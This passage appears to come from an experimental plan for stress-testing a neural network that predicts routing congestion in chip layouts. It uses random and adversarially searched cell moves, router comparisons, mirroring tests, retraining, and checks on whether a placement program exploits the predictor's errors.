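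2. Choose 50 test layouts from each version of zero-riscy. In each, move a random 1 per cent of the cells within their tiles, and repeat this 20 times. The share of serious errors shows how often harmless edits mislead the network.

3. Search for the most damaging moves on the same 100 layouts, once to lower the predicted congestion and once to increase the error. Include the unaltered layout and the worst random result among the starting points, and keep the best result found at any step, so that the search can never report less damage than they do. Run another search that uses only the network's output, in case its slopes are misleading. The results show how bad the errors near an ordinary layout can be. A further search that forbids overlapping cells would show whether finished placements are affected too.

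4. Run the router on the 100 original layouts, one randomly altered version of each and one searched version of each. Differences between the new and old maps of the original layouts show how repeatable the router is. Larger differences after the moves would mean that some pins had crossed a tile border, and the engineer would have to recalculate the errors from the new maps. If none of the 100 searched layouts has a different map, the true share for these two designs is probably below 3 per cent.

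5. Spread out the cells around the most congested tiles in each layout and run the router again. Compare the change in the prediction with the change in the map. A network that ignores small changes in cell positions would pass the tests with random and searched moves, but this comparison would expose it as under-sensitive.

6. Mirror each layout from left to right and run the router on the result. The router may break ties differently after mirroring, so the difference between its own two maps sets the tolerance. If the network's predictions differ by much more, it has learned a preference for one side that the router doesn't have. These checks need 500 router runs in total, as many as *PPAPlace* made for a single circuit.

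7. If the network fails the search, retrain it on horizontal moves only, then search afresh for damaging horizontal and vertical moves. Improvement on horizontal moves alone would mean that the network had learned to resist the training changes and little else. Train another version with RUDY boxes extended to the tile edges, and compare its accuracy on unaltered layouts to find out what that remedy costs. Repeat the test with spread-out cells on both versions, because a network that has learned to ignore small moves may also have stopped responding to real improvements.

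8. Put the network into a placement program and route the finished layouts it produces with and without the network's guidance. Predictions that are too low mainly in the guided layouts would show that the program exploits the network's errors. A network with some bad inputs nearby may still be useful if these errors are small and the guided layouts have less true congestion.
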